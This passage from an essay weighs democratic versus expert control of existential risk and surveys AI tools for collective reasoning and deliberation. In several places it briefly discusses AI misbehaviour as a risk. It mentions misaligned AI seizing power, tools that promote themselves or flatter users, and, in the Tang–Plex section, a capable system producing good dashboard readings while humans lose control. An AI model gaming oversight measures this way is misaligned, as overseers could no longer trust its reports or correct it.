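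Cremer announced the paper on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes many longtermists. Under her post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, one commenter argued that much less exotic values lead to the same priorities. He imagined somebody who wants eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. If people live for 80 years, that future contains ten trillion people. Even at 1%, they count for as much as 100 billion, more than twelve times today's population. The commenter is right that such a person would prioritize preventing extinction. But that person would not mind if technology stopped advancing, so the example doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint about treating stagnation as a catastrophe.

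### Cremer and Kemp's case for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp adopt Landemore's definition of democracy as rule by the cognitively diverse many, who have equal decision-making power and use a procedure that includes both deliberation and a way of adding up preferences, such as majority voting. They treat democracy as a matter of degree. They suggest surveys, assemblies in which people from around the world discuss the futures they want, and a more varied research field. Policy recommendations would go through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a larger number of citizens.

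One argument for including all views is that humanity's survival concerns everyone, so anyone who wants to exclude some views needs a compelling argument. This is a good reason to consult the public on how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the public will judge the size of a risk correctly.

They rely for that on Hong and Page's theorem and on Landemore's use of it, so the objections to both also apply here. They describe the theorem as showing that diverse groups are more accurate, but it concerns the search for better options. They may well be right that researchers with more varied training would notice more ways a catastrophe could unfold. That is a reason to hire such researchers, but it gives little support to putting their recommendations to a vote.

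Cremer and Kemp's argument that democracy can act as a fail-safe does not depend on a theorem. They think it extremely unlikely that a varied group of ordinary citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilisation. They worry about drastic measures because governments have often used emergencies to gain power. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a launch. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, to protect a world where individuals could easily build weapons of mass destruction. He presents it as a response to an imagined situation, but Cremer and Kemp point out that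 he drew policy implications from it and promoted the idea widely.

Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars, and that the public strongly opposes using nuclear weapons. This evidence only partly applies to existential risk. Famines happen repeatedly and voters can see them, so politicians learn that voters will punish them for allowing one, whereas nobody can learn from extinction. Self-interest makes voters resist catastrophes they expect to live to see, but not those that might happen in two hundred years. Public caution can also do harm. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that the public is too afraid of nuclear power, and a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal.

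A citizens' veto would stop some bad measures and some good ones. In an invented example, experts propose 90 wise emergency measures and 10 disastrous ones, and an assembly rejects 27 of the wise ones and 8 of the disastrous ones. The veto is worth having if a disastrous measure does at least about 3.4 times as much harm as a wise one does good. Its value therefore depends partly on whether acting or failing to act is more dangerous. A veto reduces risk when it stops an AI company from training a model that might be dangerous, but it could also stop a government from shutting down a data centre in an emergency when the shutdown would have prevented human extinction.

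### Is the IPCC democratic?

In the comments on Cremer's post, a critic who had written his doctoral thesis on democracy asked whether Cremer and Kemp would replace the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, with a citizens' assembly that had no expertise in climate science. He said the IPCC's contributors are disproportionately well-educated white men from the West who care more about the environment than the average voter does. Cremer and Kemp object to a similar lack of diversity among existential risk researchers.

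Cremer answered that the paper never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that countries with climate assemblies don't use them in place of the IPCC. Another commenter thought the IPCC was a good example of democratic deliberation, because it draws on many disciplines, represents people from around the world and works by consensus. The critic conceded that his comparison had been too simple, but still argued that giving experts a central role is hard to reconcile with the equal decision-making power in Cremer and Kemp's definition.

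The critic is right about the definition, because most people whom climate change affects have no say in what the IPCC writes. Cremer and Kemp can answer that democracy comes in degrees, and that a body with members from many countries is more democratic than a field that depends on a few donors. But if "democratic" can mean just varied and open to challenge, their epistemic argument supports much less than the assemblies and popular approval they ask for. The IPCC is also an awkward test case, because it assesses evidence and leaves governments to choose policies. The critic's other example, an independent central bank, is harder for them to answer, because it makes decisions that affect everyone and he thinks it does so better than elected politicians would.

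He also pointed out that majorities have held abhorrent views about race, women and animals, and that reformers such as Bentham and Mill were right to oppose those views. Someone replied that Bentham argued against his own privileges, whereas the techno-utopian approach has billionaires among its main backers. That is a reason to check the approach for bias, but it could suit its backers and still be correct.

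The critic expected that an assembly of the world's citizens would cut spending on AI safety and on protection against engineered viruses and nuclear war. One defender of assemblies replied that if longtermists have good arguments, they should be able to convince a random group of people who hear them out. He added that judging an assembly by whether it copies the present budget assumes that the present budget is right. Neither could point to an assembly that had tried to set such a budget, and the critic didn't want a large longtermist funder to pay for the experiment because he thought its money had better uses.

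### Effective altruism and group intelligence

*Doing EA Better* (2023) makes a similar argument about effective altruism. About ten members of the movement published it anonymously two months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised his wealth to the movement. It argues that effective altruists train individuals to reason well but neglect what makes a group intelligent. In its view, that depends more on who belongs to the group, how equal they are and whether they can disagree than on how well each member reasons. It describes the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class family, who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university.

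They propose that assemblies of members, chosen by lot, settle major questions of strategy and funding. For example, they ask what such an assembly would have said when the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the movement, tried to broker a deal between Bankman-Fried and Elon Musk over the purchase of Twitter. They also endorse Cremer's plan to make funding decisions collectively within five years. The plan would begin with small sums in a safe area, always involve subject experts, and have people debate the options before they vote.

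One reader objected that the sources don't show the scientific consensus the writers claim. He noted that one cited book is mostly about how a few people with certain traits forecast better than nearly everybody else. The writers answered that they relied mainly on one paper and one popular book, and he replied that this was too little to speak for a whole science. He was right, and the mixed research on real groups supports a much weaker claim than theirs.

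The proposals also fit together less well than they seem to, because an assembly chosen by lottery would resemble the membership. If nine in ten members are Sams, an assembly of 50 will have about 45 of them. Assemblies would take power from a few leaders, but the movement would still have to recruit different people to gain new perspectives.

The writers have better evidence about dissent. Before FTX collapsed, someone entered a contest for criticisms of the movement with an essay warning against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires. The author used a pseudonym, fearing for their career, and the essay won nothing. A related comment gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, but readers voted it down and its author eventually deleted it. Cremer reported that senior scholars had tried to stop the publication of *Democratising Risk*, largely because they feared it would offend funders.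 MacAskill and several grantmakers replied under her post that they welcomed criticism, and some offered to pay for more of it.

Both accounts could be accurate, since people may censor themselves because they misjudge what funders want. Either way, the movement loses information its members already have, and recruiting a wider variety of people would not help if they also kept quiet. FTX also fooled professional investors, who had more reason to look closely, so the episode is weak evidence that the movement's lack of variety was to blame.

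### Porter and Gibbons's case against requiring democracy

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons argue that concern for humanity's survival counts against insisting on democracy. John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or which generation they belonged to. He thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including an equal vote for everyone. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also fear belonging to a generation that earlier ones had put in danger, so they would have a reason not to rule out a system that might protect them better than democracy does.

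Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters are good at handling existential risks, most of which are remote, individually unlikely and hard to understand. Voters in a large electorate have little reason to study politics. A voter also suffers no harm from holding a false belief but may lose friends by giving it up, so many voters are irrational as well as ignorant. Politicians gain by offering benefits before the next election and leaving the costs to people who cannot yet vote. Porter and Gibbons accept that people under any government neglect the distant future, but they think elections make this worse.

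Porter and Gibbons reject the appeal to Condorcet's theorem by epistemic democrats, arguing that voters are probably right less than half the time on many important issues. They add that in most elections no option on the ballot deals with existential risk. Against the argument from diversity, they say that large groups beat small ones only if their members reach a minimum level of competence, and they doubt that electorates do. Some epistemic democrats say that ignorant voters can follow a well-informed party or newspaper. Porter and Gibbons think that choosing a reliable one takes effort that most voters won't make, and that many choose whatever entertains them or confirms their opinions.

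Their evidence about competence comes mostly from Brennan and Caplan. It gives some reason to think voters know little about engineered pandemics, but it doesn't measure what they know about them. The point about ballots doesn't depend on voters' competence, since even wise voters cannot choose an option that nobody offers. However, it counts only against elections as countries now run them. An assembly like Landemore's, which chooses its own topics, could put existential risk on its agenda.

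Present-day democracies are also richer and less prone to famine than other states. Porter and Gibbons reply that scholars disagree about whether these advantages come from voting or from other liberal institutions, such as protected rights. They also say that democracy should be compared with a liberal state without equal votes, which may not yet exist, rather than with a dictatorship. They recommend political experimentalism, which would allow societies to try some non-democratic systems as long as these protected everyone's other basic rights. They don't claim to know that any such system would be safer, or that the danger of extinction outweighs every other reason for democracy.

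This disagreement is partly about definitions. Porter and Gibbons define democracy roughly as equal and universal suffrage, and they list rule by people chosen by lot among the non-democratic systems worth trying. Landemore would call rule by lot democratic, so all three could support some of the same experiments. They would still disagree about giving more power to better-informed people, a proposal to which Estlund's demographic objection also applies.

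### No system has a record

Porter and Gibbons compare choosing a political system to betting on horses. Democracy, whose faults are well documented, is like a colt that limps past with three legs in casts. A man who has to bet quickly and hasn't seen the other horses still has reason to doubt that this colt will win every race.

We know so much about democracy's faults because people have studied it closely for decades. Nobody has examined a liberal state ruled by its best-informed citizens, which could have faults just as serious. Its rulers might think alike, protect their own privileges or stop listening to critics. The nearest real example of a small group handling an existential risk is the control of nuclear weapons, and Cremer and Kemp conclude that secrecy and centralised power made the United States less democratic but not necessarily safer. Porter and Gibbons could accept all this,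 because they claim only that nobody knows which system is best, but then their argument supports rule by experts no more than it supports democracy.

Their remedy, experimenting with political systems, is unusually hard to apply to existential risk. If the risk were the same every year, Ord's estimate of one in six per century would be about 0.18% per year. A country that tried a new system for twenty years would then have a 96% chance of seeing no catastrophe even if the system made no difference, and a 98% chance if it halved the risk for the whole world. No one could tell these two cases apart, and if a catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to study it. Porter and Gibbons therefore suggest judging systems by whether they make informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. This is sensible, but a system that plans pensions well could still mishandle an engineered virus.

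The experiments could also be dangerous. Porter and Gibbons themselves count permanent worldwide oppression as an existential catastrophe. People who have lost their votes can't vote to end an experiment they dislike, and a ruling group will seldom vote to remove itself. Running small trials with fixed end dates and protecting other rights would reduce the danger, but courts and legislatures would have to enforce these limits against the people in power.

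### Opening representative democracy to the future

Other longtermists would keep elections and add institutions focused on the long term. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, Tyler John and William MacAskill propose research institutes inside government, official assessments of how new laws would affect future generations, and citizens' assemblies and a legislative house to represent them. Political theorists have suggested constitutional clauses that protect future people, an ombudsman to enforce those clauses, quotas for young legislators, and extra weight for young people's votes.

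Porter and Gibbons accept that such reforms might make democracies more far-sighted, but they warn that the result could be "ignorant and irrational long-termism". They add that youth quotas and weighted votes break the rule of equal political liberty, so nobody can use them to show that equal liberty is safe. They are most hopeful about bodies drawn by lot, whose members could hear experts and deliberate, but they expect these bodies to have mainly advisory powers and think that a body which screened out the most ignorant citizens might do better. The objection about advisory powers has less force against John and MacAskill, whose legislative house would help to make the law. The suggested benefit of screening is again only a possibility, and it is the familiar case for epistocracy.

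Future people can't choose or dismiss the officials who speak for them in these institutions. An official could claim that almost any policy serves people in the year 2500, and none of them could contradict her. An ombudsman who dealt only with threats to human survival would have less room to invent their wishes, because nearly everyone born later would presumably have wanted earlier generations to avoid extinction, whatever they thought about taxes or space travel. This narrower mandate resembles Cremer and Kemp's proposal to study extinction apart from rival visions of a good future.

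It is also unclear how much of the problem is short-termism. If Ord's estimate is right and the risk is the same every year, a twenty-year-old who expects to live another sixty years has about a 10% chance of seeing an existential catastrophe. She could want her government to prevent one without caring about posterity. If voters like her don't demand it, they probably have not heard the estimate or do not believe it, and an ombudsman for future generations would not help them find out whether it is true.

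## What AI tools for reasoning and participatory projects have in common

A voter who wonders whether Ord's estimate is right can study the arguments herself, which might take months, or trust somebody who has. Longtermists who work on AI for epistemics hope to give her better options by making it easier to check a claim, trace its sources or look up how often its author has been right. The organisers of participatory projects also build AI tools, so that thousands of people can discuss a question and settle on an answer. The two groups are working towards the same thing if including people improves decisions, but if it doesn't, they may have little in common beyond some software.

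### Tools for finding out what is true

In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden gives three reasons to expect AI to help. Developers might make AI systems more reliably honest than most people are. Cheap AI labour would allow far more thorough investigations, so hard questions could have the overwhelming evidence that now exists only for easy ones. Researchers can also control what a model has seen, so they can test its methods on questions whose answers it can't already know. For example, they could train a model on text from before 2020 and see how well it predicts 2021.

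Finnveden also thinks the help is urgent. Very few people want a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers never intended, to seize power. So he concludes that most of the risk comes from people who will underestimate a real danger, and that excellent advice they trusted would remove much of it. This is plausible for people who misjudge the danger, but less convincing for a company that sees the danger and continues because a rival would otherwise overtake it.

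Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes five tools that developers could build with present or near-term models:

- Notes on misleading content. On the social network X, users can attach a note to a misleading post, and X displays it if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI systems would write such notes for the whole web.
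- Rhetoric highlighting. Software would underline unsupported claims, misquoted sources and loaded language while people read or write.
- Reliability tracking. A browser widget would score public figures on whether their factual claims matched the evidence, their predictions came true and they kept their promises.
- Tests of models' epistemic virtues. Public rankings would compare AI models on qualities such as calibration, meaning that things a model calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Another test swaps the company named in an otherwise identical question, to see whether a model favours its own maker.
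- Provenance tracing. A reader could click on any claim and see the chain of sources behind it, with a reliability score for each.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people dare to say. If a lie wins a politician 10 points of support but loses him 30 when exposed, lying helps him only while the chance of exposure is below one in three. Tools that raised this chance could move a society into what Forethought calls a high-honesty equilibrium, in which most public statements are reliable because lying doesn't benefit the speaker. Even people who never used the tools would gain. But this depends on the penalty, and a politician whose supporters distrust the tool loses nothing when it exposes his lie.

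Forethought accepts that most people will not go looking for such tools. It suggests building them into platforms that people already use, or giving them to experts, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never look at satellite data.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what will be hard once AI does most of the development work. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly, but it would be difficult to know which tools are right and to get people to trust them. Forecasting tools are fairly easy to check, because their predictions can be compared with what happens. Tools for clarifying concepts are harder to check, and a model that learns from what people find helpful may learn to satisfy them without clarifying anything.

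Forethought worries most that powerful tools could steer people away from the truth without anybody noticing, or that a popular but poor tool could keep its position by recommending itself. Responsible builders also have an advantage now, because a good tool for tracking misinformation takes editorial judgement, which they tend to have more of. Automation would remove that advantage, since anybody with money can buy computing power. Forethought therefore recommends open tools that outsiders can audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

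Some people in AI safety want to make collective reasoning a main defence against extinction, a strategy sometimes called societal uplift. They argue that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if humans end it, the cause will be poor understanding, poor coordination or badly steered institutions. Improving all three might therefore matter more than technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Critics doubt that the strategy would work in time. They point out that the internet once seemed likely to bring the same improvements, and that better tools could produce a few well-coordinated factions, each wrong about something important and hostile to the rest. One proponent suspects that the strategy would have to give people direct influence and power as well as aids to reasoning, which would bring it close to participation.

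### Tools for deciding together

Plurality is a movement to build technology that helps people cooperate across their differences. Its best-known advocate, Audrey Tang, was Taiwan's first digital minister. In 2015 Taiwan's government used a program called Polis to find a compromise over the arrival of Uber. Participants submit short statements and can agree or disagree with other people's, but can't reply to them. The program maps who agrees with whom and gives prominence to statements that win support from opposing groups. Tang reports in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* that three weeks of this process produced a set of ideas that became law.

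The most developed example is about fake investment advertisements, many of which used AI-generated videos of famous people. The government texted 200,000 people at random and chose a group of 447 volunteers that resembled the population. They met online in 44 groups of about ten, with AI software that transcribed the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak. One group proposed that platforms treat advertisements as probable scams until somebody signed for them, and another wanted platforms to repay victims in full. The final package had more than 85% support, and parliament passed it within months. Tang (2026) says that these fake advertisements then fell by more than 94%.

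This is better evidence than most assemblies have produced, because it concerns an outcome and not just influence over legislation. But even without an assembly, officials might have thought of making advertisers prove their identity, and no comparison shows what they would have proposed. Tang had also promised to take whatever the tables agreed on to parliament, so the assembly had a powerful sponsor.

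Tang now works on these ideas with Caroline Green at Oxford. *Civic AI*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, takes its principles from care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that begins with relationships and needs instead of rules or total welfare. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into phases, such as noticing a need, taking responsibility for it and responding to the person who receives help. Civic AI turns these into six principles for AI systems, including competence, which here means skill in giving care. The last principle calls for many small AI systems, each serving one community. Tang calls such a system a Kami, after the spirits of particular places in Shinto. It would have limited resources and an expiry date, and would need new democratic approval before its remit could grow.

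*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) focuses on how much power an AI company or regulator hands over to the public. Its Democracy Levels run from 0 to 5. A company that decides alone when to train its model is at level 0. At level 1, it takes advice from a public process. At level 2, the process writes rules that take effect unless the company vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. At level 3, the rules are binding. At level 4, a binding process starts automatically when a certain condition is met, such as a plan to train a larger model. At level 5, public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

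A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. The framework therefore has separate questions about quality, such as whether participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to a badly run process could be risky. They list the safety thresholds for releasing a model among the decisions that may deserve public control, since releases affect people who cannot opt out.

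### Which premise each tool serves

The epistemic arguments for democracy assume that voters judge well, tend not to make the same mistakes, and think differently from one another, and that at least one of the available options is good. The tools support some of these conditions much more than others.

| Tool | Competence | Independence | Cognitive diversity | The right options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
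| Notes on misleading content | Helps | May harm | Little effect | Little effect |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Helps | May harm | May harm | Little effect |
| Reliability tracking | Helps | May harm | May harm | Little effect |
| Tests of models' epistemic virtues | Helps | May harm | Little effect | Little effect |
| Provenance tracing | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Little effect |
| AI forecasting | Helps | May harm | Little effect | Helps |
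| Polis | Little effect | Little effect | Helps | Helps, with gaps |
| AI-assisted discussion | Helps | May harm | Helps or harms | Helps |

Notes give readers context they lacked. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) reports that major platforms are adopting such systems as alternatives to top-down fact-checking, so their flaws matter. Opposing camps must both approve a note, which makes the system hard for one camp to capture. But if 90% of one camp and 20% of the other find a true note helpful, the note isn't shown. The system also doesn't correct errors that both camps share. Forethought would use AI to predict which notes readers will find helpful, so that they can be published sooner, but this would raise competence only to the extent that readers find true notes helpful.

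Rhetoric highlighting could help people weigh arguments on their merits, which is one of Estlund's conditions for good discussion, but it may also flag the wrong things. Someone who has lost her savings to a fake advertisement will probably use emotional language, and an assembly on scams needs to hear from her. If every member sees the same warning beside her words, they may all discount them. Forethought estimates that checking everything one person reads in an hour would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Checking each text once for all its readers would be cheaper, but they would then all see the same verdict.

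Reliability tracking would help voters choose whom to believe, and a record of broken promises could make them better judges of politicians. But tracking could lead them all to rely on the same few highly rated commentators. It would also pose a problem for defenders of equal votes, because its track records could identify the most competent voters. Those records would show who predicts well, but not who is right about how much risk is acceptable.

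Tests of AI models matter because more and more people get their facts from them. A flattering model doesn't correct people's errors, but it leaves those errors as varied as before, so people's judgments stay as independent as they were. An honest model does correct errors, but if rankings persuade everyone to use the same one, they will all share its remaining mistakes.

Provenance tracing is the only tool on the list that directly addresses the problem of many people relying on one report. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true, and eleven newspapers, each right 70% of the time, all report it. If they investigated separately, the odds in its favour are about 11,000 to 1. If all eleven copied one source, the odds are 7 to 3. A reader who can see the sources can tell which case applies. But tracing does not create new evidence, and errors accumulate along a chain of sources. Software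 that judges each link correctly 95% of the time will get a chain of ten links entirely right only about 60% of the time.

Forecasts of what would probably follow from each option can improve both the options and people's judgements about them. The company behind the AI research assistant Elicit is working on software that would list the ways a situation could develop and estimate the chance of each. Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* distinguishes tools that raise the ceiling, by taking the best human understanding further, from tools that raise the floor for everyone. Only tools that raise the floor make a whole electorate more competent. A ceiling-raising tool used by a small panel widens the panel's lead over the public and so strengthens the case for epistocracy.

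Polis and group discussion help most with developing options. Taiwanese petitioners were divided over whether to move the country's clocks forward an hour. In structured groups, people found that both sides wanted the world to see Taiwan as distinctive, and they thought of cheaper ways to achieve that, such as a residency programme for foreigners. A yes-or-no vote would not have produced that idea. Polis favours statements that offend nobody, so a correct but unwelcome proposal could be dropped early. It also doesn't let people build on one another's ideas, as Hong and Page's relay teams do. The tables in the scam assembly allowed this, which is a good reason to use both Polis and group discussion.

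AI can help with the discussion itself by explaining documents in plain language, translating and summarising. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary may fold those 200 into a vague category or drop them, losing the kind of rare perspective that was the reason for asking so many people. Weinberg also warns that briefings adapted to each person's background could leave members of a group with different facts. That can help a group that pools its facts, but if one AI model wrote every briefing, the members would also share that model's mistakes.

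The Democracy Levels framework supplies none of the four conditions, but it includes questions about when they matter. Under its criteria, a decision is better suited to public control if it is very uncertain or benefits from diverse perspectives or local knowledge, and less suited if it is an emergency or has complex interdependencies. Landemore's argument from uncertainty supports the same conclusion about uncertain decisions. The company's decision to train a model has several of these features, so the criteria leave plenty of room for disagreement about whether the public should control it.

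### When everyone asks the same assistant

Suppose all voters ask one AI assistant whether the company's safeguards will hold, and it is right 90% of the time. If they all follow its answer, the majority is also right 90% of the time, however many people vote. The majority would be right only 70% of the time if everyone relied on one mediocre safety report, but 92% of the time if their votes followed the majority of eleven such reports with independent errors. A shared assistant therefore helps voters whose sources were poor or overlapping, but can hurt voters who had many separate ones.

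A mistaken AI assistant can lead an electorate to the wrong answer even if most voters ignore it. Suppose those who ignore it judge independently and are right 55% of the time. By the threshold that Karge credits to Goodin and Spiekermann, a large electorate can then reach the right answer only if fewer than one voter in eleven follows the assistant.

The jury theorem in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) allows for common causes of this sort, as Dietrich and Spiekermann's does, and also covers judgements with more than two possible answers. An assistant that everybody consults can count as one of these common causes, so its use doesn't break the theorem's conditions. But the assistant can make an easy problem difficult if it misleads most people.

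Having several assistants would help. If three assistants made independent errors and each was right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time, almost as often as the single assistant that is right 90% of the time. When they disagreed, people would also know that the question needed another look. Assistants from different companies often learn from similar data, so they would share some errors and the gain would be smaller.

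Both programmes also worry that people will stop thinking for themselves. Forethought fears that critical reasoning will waste away, and Tang compares letting AI make our decisions to sending a robot to the gym for us. In the jury model, this would lower voters' competence, making them less able to correct the assistant when it is wrong.

### Three versions of the shared-goals claim

The claim that truth-seeking and democratic legitimacy go together in AI strategy could mean any of the following:

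1. They need the same institutions. An institution that excludes people will tend to get things wrong, and one that tends to get things wrong will lack legitimacy.
2. They are separate aims, but one institution can serve both.
3. The two groups have different aims and use some of the same tools.

Hardly anyone in either programme argues for the strongest version of epistemic democracy. The clearest appeal to it comes from Ovadya and colleagues, who cite Estlund and Landemore for the view that democracy brings epistemic benefits that are harder to get when a few people hold power. They list this as one of three common justifications, alongside legitimising power and sharing it equally, and don't defend it further. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) says that people who argue that democratic input tracks the right values for AI typically rely on Condorcet's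 jury theorem. It objects that epistocrats could use the same theorem to argue for a panel of moral experts, and that the theorem assumes there is a fact about which answer is right.

Tang often says that "we, the people" are the superintelligence, which sounds like Landemore. But Civic AI is based on care ethics, which is about whether people have noticed and met one another's needs, not how often a procedure finds the correct answer. In the series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, to which Tang contributed, Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) mainly present assemblies as a source of legitimacy. Forethought's design sketches don't mention epistemic democracy. They argue that honest societies are safer, partly because it is harder to gain power in them by manipulating people. Ovadya and colleagues also fear that AI will concentrate power, so the two programmes have that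 concern in common, though they don't share a theory.

### A forecaster that nobody accepts

AI forecasters have recently become very good. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks language models now come close to the best people on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. Three months later, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they match or beat top human forecasters on standard questions. They are probably still worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of a stock market crash, and like human forecasters they underestimate progress in AI. Alexander adds that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously.

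Suppose, then, that a system with an excellent record on safety questions forecasts a 20% chance that the company's safeguards will fail, and the government ignores it. This case is a problem for the strongest version of the claim, because the system is accurate even though only a few engineers had any part in it. A defender could reply that what matters is what a society knows, and a forecast nobody believes adds nothing to that. This is true, but the system's problem is a lack of trust. Legitimacy is a property of decisions and authorities, and a forecast is neither. A good record is reason enough to believe a forecast, just as people believe weather forecasts without having any say in how meteorologists make them.

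The second version handles this better. Finnveden proposes that people agree to give weight to AI methods now, before anyone knows which side of a controversy the methods will support. Tang made a similar commitment by promising to take the scam assembly's conclusions to parliament. Committing before the answer is known makes it harder to reject a procedure merely because its result is unwelcome. Finnveden's commitment concerns a way of finding facts and Tang's a decision by citizens, but a government could make both. It could agree to use the forecaster's probability and let an assembly judge whether 20% was too high.

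### An accepted assembly that gets the facts wrong

In the opposite case, an assembly as popular and well run as Taiwan's hears the company's engineers, concludes by 85% to 15% that the safeguards will hold, and is wrong. One mistake doesn't make the decision illegitimate, just as a wrong verdict doesn't entitle a jailer to release the prisoner. But if such assemblies did no better than chance on questions like this, Estlund would say they had no authority to decide them. On his view, legitimacy needs a modest amount of truth-seeking, so half of the strongest version holds. The other half, that truth-seeking needs inclusion, fails in the case of the forecaster.

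The assembly would be more accurate and just as inclusive if it used the forecasting system, so a single institution can serve both aims. But its accuracy on the safeguards would come from the system, and the 447 citizens would add nothing to it. Epistemic democrats' argument depends on citizens improving the answer. Citizens can do this when they have information the software lacks, as scam victims do about what persuaded them, but it is much less likely when the question is whether a safeguard will withstand an expert attack.

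Serving both truth and legitimacy also involves trade-offs. X could show more true notes if it stopped requiring approval from opposing camps, but fewer people would trust the system. An assembly could move faster if it spent less time informing its members. In an emergency, someone might have to act before the assembly met.

AI projects for reasoning and participatory projects clearly have some tools in common. Forethought and Tang both hold up X's Community Notes as a model, and Elicit's chief executive counts group mediation and good governance as part of the same dream as forecasting. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) groups epistemic tools with coordination tools. But sharing tools gives neither side a reason to adopt the other's aim. Companies could use the same software to lobby, and in Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, Cotton-Barratt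 discusses whether coordination tools are more likely to bring healthy cooperation or collusion.

### Tang and Plex

A published conversation between Plex and Tang shows how far the two programmes agree. Plex, an AI safety organiser who writes under that name, thinks that humanity must either stop the rush towards superintelligence or solve some very hard technical problems. Tang describes three steps, and Plex likes the first two. People would first learn to control the AI they already have, such as the systems that choose posts on social media, then use those systems to coordinate better, and finally build Kamis for each community.

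Plex objects that limits on an AI system tend not to last, because a fairly capable system that can modify itself will tend to gain ability and influence, and companies with fewer limits on their AI will make more money. Tang asks why, in that case, companies stopped making Freon, which damaged the ozone layer. Plex answers that reasonably good replacements made Freon fairly cheap to give up, and that nobody has yet held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. Tang replies that under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such chemicals, governments set the deadline before the replacements were viable at scale, and this forced companies to develop them. The treaty shows that a deadline can speed up the search for a safe substitute, but Tang still has to show that bounded AI can be one.

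They also disagree about measurement. Tang would publish dashboards of what communities prefer and how polarised they are, so that everyone could see if AI systems were drifting away from what people want. Plex expects a capable enough system to learn to produce good readings while people lose control in ways the dashboards don't cover, though the dashboards might delay this. This would repeat the accepted assembly's mistake, but it would be harder to notice because the evidence people rely on would itself be misleading.

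Plex and Tang agree most strongly about collective understanding. Plex complains that any three alignment researchers will have more than three opinions, and different definitions too. Tang thinks that methods for translating between political vocabularies, such as "climate justice" and the religious phrase "creation care", could also work for researchers. Plex adds that researchers can't check some plans without trying them, and trying a bad one could be fatal. Tang suggests simulations. Plex thinks these give useful evidence but can't replace a theory, because a very capable system that knows it could defeat people may behave differently from a toy one.

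Tang expects that a well-coordinated humanity would stop if the researchers found that the next step was too dangerous. Plex agrees that this would count as winning, though it is very ambitious, and afterwards called Tang's approach among the most useful around. Plex still expects that powerful AI will need a general theory of alignment, and hopes that better coordination will make people more likely to find one.

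## Technical questions about AI risk: where the assumptions fail

Tang hopes that humanity would stop if researchers found the next step in AI too dangerous. This assumes that researchers can find out how dangerous it is. The company in the running example faces a smaller version of the same problem, because it needs to know how likely its safeguards are to fail. Most of the assumptions behind the epistemic case for democracy hold only weakly for questions like these, and several hold only weakly for experts as well.

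### The town bridge

Peter imagines a town deciding whether to build a bridge. The decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable, and the town engineer, who has the expertise to judge, says it would be. Peter thinks a vote on the bridge's stability would be redundant, or perhaps even crazy.

She draws a general problem from this case, which she calls the authority dilemma. A person has epistemic authority on a subject if her word gives other people sufficient reason to believe what she says. A society can follow such a person, which isn't democratic, or it can vote anyway, but then it needs a reason for voting other than finding the truth, such as treating people as equals. Anyone who defends democracy because it finds correct decisions therefore seems to need a judge of correctness, and that judge could have made the decisions herself.

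Peter thinks that Estlund faces the same problem, since somebody must know which decisions are correct before anyone can say that democracy finds them more often than chance would. In her view, an argument from the jury theorem avoids the problem only if it starts from a situation where nobody knows the correct decision. Hannon doubts that it avoids the problem even then, because claiming that voters do better than chance already requires knowing some of the right answers.

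The dilemma is weaker when each person knows a different part of the answer. If twenty people each saw part of a car accident, none of them can say what happened, but together they may work it out. Although they have no expert to defer to, we have good reason to expect the group to do better than any one member. Peter allows for such cases when she mentions issues on which each participant has some of the relevant information.

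She also sees a role for democracy where the experts disagree. In her example, a committee has to decide whether a new minimum wage would greatly increase unemployment. The experts have the same data, and discussion reveals no overlooked evidence or mistakes. Parliament, the newspapers and people's families are divided in the same way. Peter argues that if each side thinks the other is equally likely to be wrong, both should become less confident, and each owes the other a response. If two friends split a restaurant bill and one says they owe £26 each while the other says £28, both should doubt their arithmetic. But if the other says £280, which is more than the whole bill, the first can ignore it. In a short essay on the same theme, Peter says that there is a strong case for democracy when nobody can advise us on the right decision.

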